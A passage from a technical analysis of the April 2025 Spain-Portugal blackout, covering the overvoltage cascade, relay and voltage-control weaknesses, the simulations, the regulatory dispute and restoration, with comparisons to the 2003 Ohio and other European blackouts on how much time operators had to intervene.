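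By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, but the grid now depended on plants that could not respond if the voltage rose. In *The Iberian Blackout*, a technical analysis based on the panel's report, Albustami and Taha list what was absorbing reactive power in southern Spain just beforehand. Plants at fixed power factor, whose reactive power did not depend on the voltage, were absorbing 2,300 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr, the reactive counterpart of megawatts), more than 60 per cent of the total. Shunt reactors were absorbing 1,300 MVAr and conventional plants only 74. Another 2,700 MVAr of reactor capacity was not in use.

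### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres trip, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
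| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open; those to Morocco have already done so |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, shuts down |

During the first 48 seconds, smaller wind and solar units also lost about 208 megawatts. Some reduced output quickly and others disconnected, and the panel could not establish why. Over the same period, local distribution networks drew about 317 megawatts more from the transmission grid, partly because high voltage was shutting down rooftop solar inverters and partly because ordinary equipment uses more power at higher voltage.

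The extra demand raised the voltage further. The south-west had a large surplus of renewable power, which travelled to the rest of the country on long lines. Such lines absorb reactive power when they are heavily loaded. When local customers used more of the surplus, some of the lines carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power.

The three rounds of trips removed 2,010 megawatts in 21 seconds. Investigators used the fall in frequency to estimate the full loss at about 2,200 megawatts, according to Modern Power Systems. Losing 2,200 megawatts out of about 30,000 would not normally black out a peninsula with links to a continental grid. The frequency fell because plants were tripping in response to excessive voltage.

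The rise was too brief to count as a voltage violation on Europe's official scale for grid incidents, which requires an excess lasting more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reprinted in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The earlier oscillations had not breached any criterion on the scale either.

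### How one trip led to the next

A plant at fixed power factor absorbs reactive power in proportion to its output. The power factor is cos φ, so the earlier formulas for P and Q give Q = P tan φ. For a power factor of 0.98, tan φ is about 0.203, so a reduction of 500 megawatts in output removes

0.203 × 500 ≈ 100 MVAr

of absorption. Nothing had failed at this point. The plants had simply reduced their output, and their settings reduced absorption along with it, while the voltage was rising and the grid needed more.

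The Granada trip removed 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption at once, more than the whole 48-second reduction had. At a power factor of 0.98, a 355-megawatt plant would have been absorbing only about 72 MVAr. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing more than twice that, so losing them raised the voltage correspondingly more. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) records another 165 MVAr lost when the largest of the Badajoz trips disconnected 582 megawatts.

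Each loss raised the voltage at the plants still running. If a trip removes absorption Q, and each MVAr lost raises the voltage at a neighbouring plant by S kilovolts, that plant reaches its own trip setting when

S × Q ≥ h,

where h is the gap between its present voltage and the setting. The effects of successive trips add up. Suppose every trip raises the voltage elsewhere by 2 kilovolts, and three remaining plants are 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 kilovolts below their settings. One trip disconnects the nearest to its limit. The total rise is then 4 kilovolts, which disconnects the next, and the third goes when the rise reaches 6. Two of the three plants could have survived any single trip.

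In 2003, when a line failed, the remaining lines took on the power it had carried. In the Iberian blackout, the loss of reactive power absorption raised the voltage at the remaining plants. The cascade could spread while lines were well below their thermal limits, so an operator looking for overloaded lines would have found little cause for concern.

Before the first trip, the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute. The panel's static models, which calculate successive steady states of the grid, reproduce only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. Incomplete records from distribution companies and generators made the events harder to reconstruct.

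### Five weaknesses that left the grid exposed

The panel found no single root cause. It found several weaknesses that were harmless enough separately to have persisted for years.

**Spain's operating limits were close to the trip settings.** Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435 on occasion, an interpretation of the rules that its regulator confirmed. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. At the top of Spain's permitted range, the grid therefore had a margin of 5 kilovolts, or none, before plants were entitled to disconnect. With a ceiling of 420, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kilovolts.

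This does not explain the Granada trip, however. When the transformer there disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European standard.

**Relays set without regard to the wider grid.** The relay at Granada measured voltage on the plants' side of the transformer, where their own 220-kilovolt network began. It tripped without delay at 10 per cent above nominal, or 242 kilovolts. At the transformer's nominal ratio, 417.9 kilovolts on the grid side corresponds to about 230 on the plants' side, well below that limit. But the transformer had a fixed tap that made the voltage on the plants' side higher than the nominal ratio implies. Red Eléctrica could therefore have measured a normal voltage on its side while the plants were about to disconnect.

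The panel found similar faults at other plants. Some had protection set below the required limits, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The Spanish government had reached a similar finding in June 2025. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, quotes the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, telling reporters that some generators disconnected before the voltage exceeded the legal thresholds.

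Divided ownership made such faults harder to correct. Many Spanish wind and solar plants share a substation and connecting lines that belong to a third party, so a plant's owner may not own the relay that disconnects it. In March 2026 Spain's regulator, the CNMC (2026), called for a clearer division of responsibility in these shared networks and for grid operators to have a better view of them.

Spanish rules at the time required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they did not respond to the rising voltage. Many of them also had no limit on how fast they could change output. When the market schedule changed, their reactive power could shift about as abruptly as if an operator had switched a large piece of equipment.

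**Weak support from conventional plants.** A Spanish procedure dating from 2000 required conventional generators above 30 megawatts to help control voltage. Each set its own reactive power using a formula based on the local voltage. Red Eléctrica checked compliance only afterwards, from 12 samples an hour, and a generator passed if at least 9 met the target. The procedure did not state how quickly a generator had to respond, and there was no penalty for missing the target. On the morning of the blackout, several plants met the target in fewer than 75 per cent of samples.

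The panel did not call this a breach, since some plants may have had exemptions. In any case, the samples were too far apart for the hourly check to reliably catch a plant that failed to respond to the voltage rise. They were taken every five minutes, and the whole sequence from 12:32:00 to the loss of the last link took 84 seconds.

Idle shunt reactors could have absorbed far more reactive power than the equipment that tripped at Granada had been absorbing, but operators had to decide which ones to connect and then send the commands. The panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. EPRI notes that Spain made little use of automatic switching and had few of the electronic devices that adjust reactive power within a fraction of a second.

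### What part renewables played

The panel rejected the explanation that renewables caused the blackout, although all three rounds of major trips involved wind or solar plants. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

When the panel simulated the collapse with more inertia, the peninsula still lost step with the rest of Europe. Critics of renewables often point to inertia because solar panels have no heavy rotors to slow a fall in frequency. In this collapse, the trips had so quickly weakened the forces that hold generators in step that heavier rotors could not have helped.

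Cortinas's distinction is sound, because the same solar plants, with different settings, could have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose. But the share of renewables also mattered, because on a sunny day they displace conventional plants, which were the only generators that Spanish rules required to regulate voltage.

### Why load shedding did not stop it

As frequency fell, automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal disconnected pumps at hydroelectric plants and then blocks of customers. The panel found that both countries' schemes worked as designed.

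The load-shedding relays were designed for a shortage of generation. They act on falling frequency, so they did nothing during the minute when voltage was climbing. By the time frequency fell to their settings, the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid, and high voltage was widespread. Disconnecting customers then further reduced the absorption of reactive power.

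Some of the disconnected districts had rooftop solar panels. Disconnecting one removes its generation as well as its demand, so it may barely reduce the shortage. Some schemes block disconnection when a district is sending power back to the grid, but the panel had too few records from local networks to fully assess how this had worked. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that load shedding had worked correctly on its own grid but that it could not assess what had happened in the distribution networks.

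### A simulated collapse

Albustami and Taha tested whether this mechanism could bring down a large grid by itself. They used a synthetic network of 2,000 buses, the points where lines, plants and loads connect. They made one region of 431 buses resemble Spain in some respects, though the network was not a model of Spain. There they placed 16 renewable plants, all running at fixed power factor. Three of these matched the first plants to trip at Granada and Badajoz.

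The grid did not collapse in their first version. They reproduced the reconnection of lines, the cut in exports and a fall in renewable output, but in 57 runs no conventional generator tripped and the region never separated from its neighbours. At most four renewable plants were lost.

They then made the region more like Spain was just before the voltage rise. They raised the number of renewable plants to 26, again all at fixed power factor, and left only 12 conventional generators running. They weakened the links to the rest of the grid, added rooftop solar and 1,600 MVAr of surplus reactive power, and slowed the conventional plants' response to voltage. The most exposed renewable plant started at 9 per cent above nominal voltage, one percentage point below its trip setting, and most plants had to stay above that setting for a second before tripping.

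The only disturbance imposed in the simulation was a reduction of 708 megawatts in renewable output over 48 seconds, the sum of the 500 and 208 megawatts lost in Spain. Everything else resulted from the action of the relays. After 14.2 seconds the voltage at a plant named after Seville reached its limit, and a second later the plant tripped, removing 173 MVAr of reactive power absorption. This raised the voltage at other plants by up to 1.1 percentage points, and fourteen more tripped within two seconds. The region lost synchronism with its neighbours and separated from them 4.1 seconds after the first trip.

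Load shedding then cut 6,600 megawatts of demand in half a second, and the voltage at the plants rose to 31 per cent above nominal. The remaining renewable plants tripped, as did nine of the 12 conventional generators, eight of them because of overvoltage. This is the clearest illustration of how load shedding can deepen such a collapse, although the real grid may not have reacted as violently.

The pair then repeated the run with one condition changed at a time.

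| Condition changed | Renewable plants tripped before separation | Time from first plant trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 16 | 4.1 seconds |
| No reduction in renewable output | 0 | No separation |
| Renewable plants regulate voltage | 0 | No separation |
| No overvoltage relays at renewable plants | 0 | Separation 84.2 seconds into the run |
| Tripped plants' absorption stays on the grid | 6 | 40.0 seconds |
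| No added reactive surplus | 4 | 17.3 seconds |
| No rooftop solar | 26 | 6.0 seconds |
| Conventional plants respond normally to voltage | 17 | 2.2 seconds |
| Relays wait 0.05 seconds instead of 1 | 26 | 2.3 seconds |
| Most exposed plant starts 2 points below its limit | 14 | 9.9 seconds |
| Most exposed plant starts 3 points below its limit | 4 | 17.2 seconds |

The most informative run kept the tripped plants' reactive power absorption on the grid. A real plant could not keep absorbing after it trips, but the run separates the effect of losing absorption from the effect of losing generation. Five plants still tripped within three seconds, and then the cascade stopped. The region separated later, but only after slow swings had built up over many cycles. The rapid collapse therefore depended on the lost absorption.

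In this model, voltage regulation by the renewable plants prevented every plant trip, although the highest voltage reached 9.9 per cent above nominal, just under the 10 per cent limit. A normal response from the conventional plants did not prevent the cascade in the model. It delayed the first trip by 4.5 seconds, but the cascade then ran faster. Five of the 12 conventional generators had started at their limit for absorbing reactive power, so they could not absorb any more.

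The model differed from the real event in four ways. Its voltage rose more slowly, by about 10 kilovolts in 48 seconds when no plants tripped. Its first trip was at Seville instead of Granada. Its links to neighbouring regions were still stronger than Spain's. It also lost generation faster, with 2,870 megawatts gone within 1.8 seconds of the first trip.

Albustami and Taha compare their simulated 4.1 seconds with the 5.1 seconds that actually passed between the first Badajoz trip and the opening of the lines to France. The real interval is 24 seconds when measured from the Granada trip. The simulation matches the final burst well, but not the 19-second pause between the Granada and Badajoz trips. When they set Granada closest to its limit, it did trip first, and separation took 9.0 seconds.

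Making the simulated grid collapse instead of survive also took many changes. Most were based on figures in the panel's report, but the share of rooftop solar was an assumption. The runs are good evidence that overvoltage trips can collapse a large grid within seconds, but weaker evidence about which single fix would have prevented the blackout in Spain.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel had no mandate to assign liability, as the CNMC reminded a parliamentary committee in testimony published by the Congreso de los Diputados. Spain's grid operator, utilities and regulator have each drawn their own conclusions from the panel's work.

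In a press release a year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) stated that it "no falló" (did not fail). It pointed to one generating plant that people in the industry had discussed as the origin from the first hours, and that the investigation later found important in the sequence of events.

The utilities blame Red Eléctrica. In June 2026, Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, argued that Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had failed to correct a known weakness despite repeated warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

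There had been warnings. Evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, showed that disconnections of plants and customers' installations had increased by a factor of 4.5 between 2021 and 2023. High voltage caused more disconnections on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. Control-room recordings also emerged. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* describes one from 7 April, in which a distribution control centre in Seville told Red Eléctrica that it had a "brutal" voltage problem. The complaint was about low voltage, so the recording is weaker evidence than it sounds, but it does suggest that control of both high and low voltage was poor.

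The CNMC has opened cases against both sides. It announced the first on 17 April 2026 and more a week later (CNMC, 2026). Published totals vary as the number has grown. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reported 56, while Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout* reported around 100, with possible fines of up to €60 million. The regulator says that the blackout had many causes and that opening a case does not mean a company caused it.

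Only three cases involve alleged very serious offences. One is against Red Eléctrica, another is against Iberdrola over the Cofrentes nuclear plant, and the third is against the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's association insists that its members' cases have nothing to do with the blackout. If so, Red Eléctrica is the only company facing a very serious charge over the blackout.

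The CNMC is not close to a final ruling on Red Eléctrica. In October 2026, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last. By 3 December it had calculated the first proposed fines, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). These are for minor infringements, for which the maximum fine is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

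In November the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for operating the grid in 2025 by 84 per cent. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) attributes the cut to the company's heavy use of gas-fired plants to stabilise the grid and to errors in its forecasts, so it was not a penalty for the blackout.

The panel's findings support Red Eléctrica's argument that generators tripped too early and gave less voltage support than the formula called for. They also support the utilities' argument that Red Eléctrica ran the grid with few plants able to regulate voltage and with many reactors idle. The utilities' argument is stronger in one respect, because a plant owner could not know how its relay settings would combine with those of a hundred others, whereas Red Eléctrica was responsible for the whole grid and had seen disconnections increase for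 years. Red Eléctrica was also working under rules, which neither side wrote alone, that kept renewable plants from regulating voltage and let conventional plants miss their targets without penalty.

### Restoration

Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Digital Substation. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, so operators began with the few that can start without it, mainly hydroelectric ones. Each of these "black-start" plants supplies a small area, and operators then enlarge the areas and join them. At every step, they have to keep generation and demand in balance, with very little inertia to absorb mistakes. Operators also extended power inwards from France and Morocco.

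By 15:30 eight such islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to form islands failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Solar plants made some islands unstable because operators could not control how much power the plants fed in. Telephone systems failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the grid operators' own lines kept working.

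Portugal reconnected to the European grid at 18:36 and fully restored its transmission grid by 00:22. Spain restored its own at about 04:00, roughly 15 and a half hours after the collapse. By 06:00 more than 99.5 per cent of supply was back, according to Smartgridsinfo (2025), and the grid met a morning peak of 28,677 megawatts at about 08:35. After the 2003 blackout, parts of the United States waited up to four days for power.

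The CNMC judged the recovery "swift and effective" after inspecting nine hydroelectric plants and a distribution company. But it also found that nobody had ever tested the full restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some of the plants the emergency plans relied on were unavailable that day, so operators had to restart the grid with others.

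## Time available and time needed: when people could still have intervened

Operators can save a failing grid only if they finish responding before their options run out. The time available is the interval from the first observable sign of trouble to the last moment at which an available action would still suffice. The time needed is the time people take to detect the trouble, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. Correction is possible when

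detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time available.

A sign counts as observable if an instrument or a person could have reported it, whether or not anyone looked. If the time available began only when an operator noticed a sign, an overlooked failure would seem to have left people no time to intervene.

An emergency can have several deadlines, one for each possible response. Cutting off a few customers may be enough at 15:30, but by 16:00 only a far larger cut would work. A gas-fired plant may take longer to start than the whole emergency lasts.

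### Ohio: an hour that went unused

| Interval on 14 August 2003 | Clock times | Length | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm failure to first main line loss | 14:14 to 15:05:41 | 52 minutes | Discover the alarm failure while the grid was still secure |
| First line loss to loss of Sammis-Star | 15:05:41 to 16:05:57 | 60 minutes | Cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron |
| Third line loss to loss of Sammis-Star (the last part of that hour) | 15:41:35 to 16:05:57 | 24 minutes | The same, but with a larger cut |
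| Loss of Sammis-Star to end of cascade | 16:05:57 to about 16:13 | 7 minutes | Probably nothing |

Detecting the problem took most of this time. Sammis-Star tripped 112 minutes after the alarms stopped. An operator told the computer staff that something was wrong 88 minutes into that period, just after the third line had failed for good.

The official investigations differ slightly on when the operators noticed the alarm failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* treats that call, at 15:42, as the first evidence that anyone in the control room doubted the computers. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* puts the delay at more than 90 minutes, which means 15:44 or later. The difference may come from the operators' logs, in which the east desk operator recorded learning of the failure at 15:45.

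The west desk's log has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, but it seems unlikely that the operator wrote it then. When he called the computer staff at 15:42, he described the problem as if he had just worked it out, and the Task Force warns that staff may have written the entries later. If he did write it at 14:14, he detected the problem immediately, and the real failure was that he told nobody for an hour and a half.

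Hints of the alarm failure appeared long before 15:42. At 14:19 a caller and a control room operator discussed three remote terminals that had stopped working. At 14:32 FirstEnergy's scheduling staff remarked that the totals on the system's pages had not changed after they entered new schedules. NERC found that a full test after the 15:08 restart would have exposed the alarm failure, with 58 minutes left before Sammis-Star tripped.

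FirstEnergy may not have detected the first line loss that afternoon. The company said it found the line out of service while looking into MISO's call of 15:36, but the Task Force found nothing in the logs or telephone transcripts to show that anyone at FirstEnergy knew of the loss before the blackout was over.

Once the operators suspected trouble, they could not work out the cause. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, which left about 20 minutes to intervene. At 15:48 an operator sent staff to the Star substation, and from 15:50 he asked for staff at other substations. The operators thought their instruments could not show what was happening there, but the instruments were still collecting accurate data. At 15:56 the operators were still blaming another company's grid, so they never got as far as deciding what to do.

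Delay also increased the load FirstEnergy needed to disconnect, and so the time needed, while reducing the time available. If the company had started at 15:10, even the larger of the Task Force's two early cuts, 1,000 megawatts spread over the 31 minutes to 15:41, would have meant disconnecting about 32 megawatts a minute. Starting at 15:45, it would have had to disconnect about 72 megawatts a minute to reach the necessary 1,500 in time.

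NERC gives higher figures for the cut needed, 2,000 megawatts after the loss of the third line and 2,500 after the substation failure at 15:59. The investigations may have aimed at different margins. The Task Force based its figure on FirstEnergy's own rating for Sammis-Star. After that cut, the line would still have been about 23 per cent over the lower limit that neighbouring companies used. If NERC's figures are right, the last 20 minutes were less useful for intervening than the Task Force's estimate implies.

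The investigations also disagree about whether operators could have restored a lost line. NERC lists reconnecting Harding-Chamberlin by hand as an emergency step that informed operators could have considered. In the Task Force's model, restoring both Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper would have brought all the smaller lines back within their emergency limits. But the trees that had shorted the lines were still there, and the Task Force thought it unlikely that either line would have held. Load shedding was the only action that could reasonably be expected to work.

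FirstEnergy had an hour to intervene, which was probably enough, since the rules expected operators to restore security within 30 minutes. But according to NERC, the company had neither enough spare generation to relieve the overload within half an hour nor an adequate means of shedding load. Even with working alarms, FirstEnergy would have had to improvise, but it would have had time to do so.

AEP's control room operators spotted the overload on the Star-South Canton line about three minutes after Hanna-Juniper failed, and six to seven minutes before Star-South Canton failed too. They asked for cuts in scheduled power sales, which could not have taken effect in time. The Task Force points out that this slow procedure was never meant for an overload already in progress. The rules for that case called for immediate steps, such as changing generators' output or cutting off customers.

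The Task Force states that after the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57, neither operators nor automatic equipment could have limited the cascade. NERC says more cautiously that stopping it would have been "difficult or impossible" with the equipment installed. Elsewhere, however, the Task Force reports that automatic low-voltage load shedding, which northern Ohio did not have, might have acted at or before 16:09:06 and removed enough load to prevent later overloads. Automatic devices might therefore have had three minutes more than operators, who had to telephone substations and could have done little in that time.

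### Spain: half an hour of signs, then seconds

In the Iberian collapse, a reasonable deadline for intervening is the first major trip, near Granada at 12:32:57, because after it each loss of generation helped to cause the next. No Iberian event marks the deadline as clearly as the loss of the Sammis-Star line does in Ohio. The length of the warning depends on which event is counted as the first sign of trouble.

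| Sign on 28 April 2025 | Time | Interval to the Granada trip |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage begins to vary markedly | Shortly after 10:30 | About 2 hours |
| First oscillation begins | 12:03 | 30 minutes |
| Second oscillation ends | 12:22 | 11 minutes |
| Voltage begins its final climb | 12:32:00 | 57 seconds |

After the Granada trip, 22 seconds passed before Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and 27 before the last link shut down.

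ENTSO-E's expert panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds, which began at about 12:32:46 if counted back from the loss of the last link. No major plant had tripped by then. Even an operator who noticed the final voltage climb immediately would have had less than a minute to diagnose it, choose which shunt reactors to connect and send the commands. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found that only generators that regulate voltage continuously, direct-current links and STATCOMs (fast electronic devices, of which Spain had few) could have limited the voltage that quickly.

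Earlier in the day, voltage drifted over minutes and operators could control it manually. According to ENTSO-E, the reactors they connected by hand helped steady it until 12:32. Manual control failed when the voltage rose within seconds.

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio lacked information that would have given them most of an hour to act, but Spain's operators would not have had time to act at 12:32:00 even with perfect information.

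### Did the earlier signs show what was coming?

To prevent the Iberian blackout, people had to act before 12:32, and they arguably had reason to. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that voltage varied significantly from shortly after 10:30. Two oscillations followed. Red Eléctrica knew that few plants able to regulate voltage were running, and high voltage had disconnected plants less than a week before.

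The counterargument is that most of these were signs of some other danger, or of none in particular. The oscillations were a sign that generators might fall out of step, and by 12:32:00 the operators seemed to have dealt with them. Voltage was within limits, so an operator looking at the screen then would have seen a grid that had recovered.

Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents would not have changed that impression. It rates the Granada trip, which began the rapid collapse, at 0 out of 3, according to the section of the panel's report reprinted by gruizlegal. The scale is meant for classifying incidents afterwards, not for raising alarms. But its thresholds reflect what European grid operators had learned to regard as serious, and the loss of one transformer did not meet them.

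Contingency analysis had a similar gap. Albustami and Taha point out that it checks steady voltages on the transmission grid but not the limits of relays inside the plants. A relay can trip while the transmission voltage is normal, as happened at Granada, so a grid could pass every N-1 check and still be one trip away from a cascade.

The pair designed a calculation to fill this gap. For each event that might come next, such as a plant reducing output or an operator reconnecting a line, it estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the second or so in which that relay would act. It then works out which relays would trip and whether any fast source of reactive power could prevent those trips. In simulations on four test networks and the 2,000-bus grid, the method flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' reaction time, and no plant it classified as safe tripped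 in that time.

Those results suggest that the danger was detectable in principle, though not with the tools that control rooms normally use. The method requires each plant's relay settings and the voltage its relays measure. Where those data are missing, it returns the result that safety can't be established. It might have returned that result for much of south-west Spain, because many relay settings in the country did not match the rules and some plants were disconnected by relays that belonged to others. Even that result would have been useful, because operators would have learned that they did not know how close the plants were to tripping.

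An operator who recognised the danger when the second oscillation ended at 12:22 would have had about ten minutes of calm in which to act. Connecting a shunt reactor by hand takes far less time than that, and more than 40 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was still idle when the calm ended. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so connecting the idle reactors might well have been enough.

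Reconnecting all the reactors also carried a risk, because voltage might have dropped too low if a third oscillation followed. Readings were normal and there had been two recent episodes of low voltage, so leaving some reactors off was defensible. If the operators made a mistake, it was failing to predict what would happen, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had missed events that had already occurred.

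By then it was too late for other remedies. Gas-fired plants that could regulate voltage start too slowly to have helped after 12:03, so the last chance to use them was probably when Red Eléctrica chose not to replace the generator that had dropped out the night before. Plant owners and regulators could have changed relay settings and the fixed-power-factor rule at any time in the preceding years. People had ample warning over those years, because disconnections had been rising since 2021.

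The panel aimed its recommendations at these longer intervals. According to Power Magazine, the panel wants indicators that reveal a weakened grid before an incident, and a routine check after every unexpected plant disconnection. It also asks grid operators to keep more fast-acting reactive power in reserve and to set alarms suited to rapid voltage changes, according to Enlit. Better alarms would help only if they sounded well before 12:32 or triggered automatic equipment.

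The signs before 12:32 justified precautions because they showed that Spain's voltage control was poor, but they did not show that the grid was minutes from collapse.

### Do cascades outrun operators?

Whether the Task Force was right that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started depends on when a cascade starts.

In Ohio, one disconnection was already making the next more likely at 15:32, when the Hanna-Juniper line failed while carrying extra load from the first lost line. For another half hour, people could still have stopped the cascade. The Task Force dates the start of the cascade later, to the loss of the Sammis-Star line, after which it thought people could do nothing. This makes it nearly true by definition that people can't stop a cascade once it starts.

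The rapid phase of both blackouts was too fast for people to intervene. No operator could have diagnosed and countered the Iberian trips in 27 seconds. In North America, the last four minutes involved hundreds of generators, and power flows reversed within seconds. During the slow phase in Ohio, operators did have time to intervene, twice as much as the rules allowed, but they lost it to a stalled program, an incomplete test and poor communication.

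It is harder to determine how much time operators had in Spain, because the blackout had no comparable slow phase. In Ohio, important lines failed one by one, and each failure was a definite event that a working alarm would have detected. In Spain, disturbances came and went over half an hour, and the operators' successful response to them helped create the next problem. Operators had 30 minutes if the count starts at 12:03, but 57 seconds if it starts at the first sign of the actual mechanism, a fast rise in voltage. The 57 seconds is the better measure of the time to correct the failure, since nobody can diagnose a process that has not begun. The 30 minutes is the time in which operators could have made the grid safer without knowing exactly what threatened it.

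Both cases also come from a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about blackouts, which are the disturbances that nobody stopped. When an operator notices an overload and sheds load in time, the result is a minor incident. We can learn from these two blackouts how people run out of time, but not how often they intervene successfully.

### Have cascades become faster?

The North American cascade took seven minutes from the loss of Sammis-Star, and the Iberian one took 27 seconds from the Granada trip. Four other European events make it doubtful that newer grids fail faster. The figures below for those four events are rounded from commonly published timelines.

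| Event | Warning before the rapid phase | Length of the rapid phase |
|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | 60 minutes from the first main line loss | 7 minutes |
| Italy, September 2003 | 24 minutes between the first and second line losses | About 12 seconds until Italy separated from the European grid, then about 2.5 minutes to blackout |
| Europe, November 2006 | About 30 minutes after a planned line disconnection | About 20 seconds until the grid split into three |
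| Europe, January 2021 | Heavy power flows, but no earlier failure | About 43 seconds until the grid split in two |
| Western Balkans, June 2024 | 12 minutes between the first and second line losses | About 3 minutes |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 57 seconds of rising voltage, or 30 minutes counting the oscillations | 27 seconds |

Italy's blackout came six weeks after the North American one and began similarly, when a heavily loaded Swiss line arced to a tree. About ten minutes later, the Swiss coordinators telephoned Italy and asfor a reduction in imports, which took effect after roughly ten minutes more. People had detected the problem, agreed on a response and carried it out before the second line failed, but the reduction was too small. This is why the definition of time available requires the action to be sufficient.

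In 2006 the operators' own action set off the rapid phase. A German grid company had switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. About half an hour later another line was close to its limit, and staff changed the connections at a substation to try to relieve it. Under time pressure, they skipped most of the diagnosis and did not calculate the effect. The change increased the flow on the line, which tripped within seconds, leaving the grid worse off than if they had waited.

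The 2021 split began when one overloaded connection tripped inside a Croatian substation. There was no general blackout, even though operators had no time to intervene in the next 43 seconds. Automatic systems cut off large industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance, and the two parts of the grid were reconnected in about an hour.

The 2024 Balkan blackout was more like Ohio's in 2003 than Spain's in 2025, because lines were lost to vegetation and voltage then collapsed. Power Magazine reports that the Iberian panel nonetheless found its root causes remarkably similar to those in Spain. The shared cause was presumably weak voltage control, since voltage fell in the Balkans but rose in Spain.

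These events are not evidence that the rapid phase has become shorter. Italy's separation from its neighbours in 2003 and the European grid's split in 2006 both took less time than the Iberian collapse. In the 1965 blackout of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, one relay disconnected a line near Niagara Falls, and the four lines beside it tripped within about three seconds. Relays have acted in fractions of a second for many decades, so grids that depend on them have long been able to fail quickly.

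The evidence better supports the claim that warnings have become shorter or harder to read. In each of the three events from 2003 and 2006, operators had at least 24 minutes after a definite change to the grid. In the three since 2021, they had 12 minutes, none, and either a minute or half an hour, depending on which sign is counted as the warning. This suggests a trend but can't establish one, because there are only six events, they were chosen for being famous or recent, and they don't share one mechanism.

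Albustami and Taha give physical reasons to take the possibility seriously. They argue that modern grids are more likely to run at high voltage with little margin because more plants connect through inverters, fewer conventional generators run in some areas, high-voltage lines are lightly loaded, output changes faster, and less information is available about voltages inside plants and local networks. A small disturbance could then start a cascade before anything has visibly failed.

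Low inertia is a weaker explanation, at least for Spain. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* cites the panel's simulations with more inertia and the panel's conclusion that the key problem was ineffective voltage control. Existing equipment can correct poor voltage control.

Overvoltage may also be a less exceptional cause of blackouts than it first appeared. Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E's investigation attributed North Macedonia's May 2025 blackout to overvoltage as well. That blackout and the Iberian one came within a month of each other, after none of this kind on record, which gives grid operators reason to look for the same weakness elsewhere. But two cases don't show whether people are getting less time to intervene. To find that out, researchers would need to measure the same intervals in many disturbances, including those that operators or automatic equipment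 contained.

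## Tight coupling: why a local fault spreads, and what stops it

In northern Ohio, the cascade could no longer be stopped an hour after the first main line failed, whereas Spain's last link to France shut down 27 seconds after the Granada trip. The sociologist Charles Perrow would call this a difference in coupling, which is how quickly a failure in one part of a system reaches the others and how much slack absorbs it on the way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

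### Perrow's two properties

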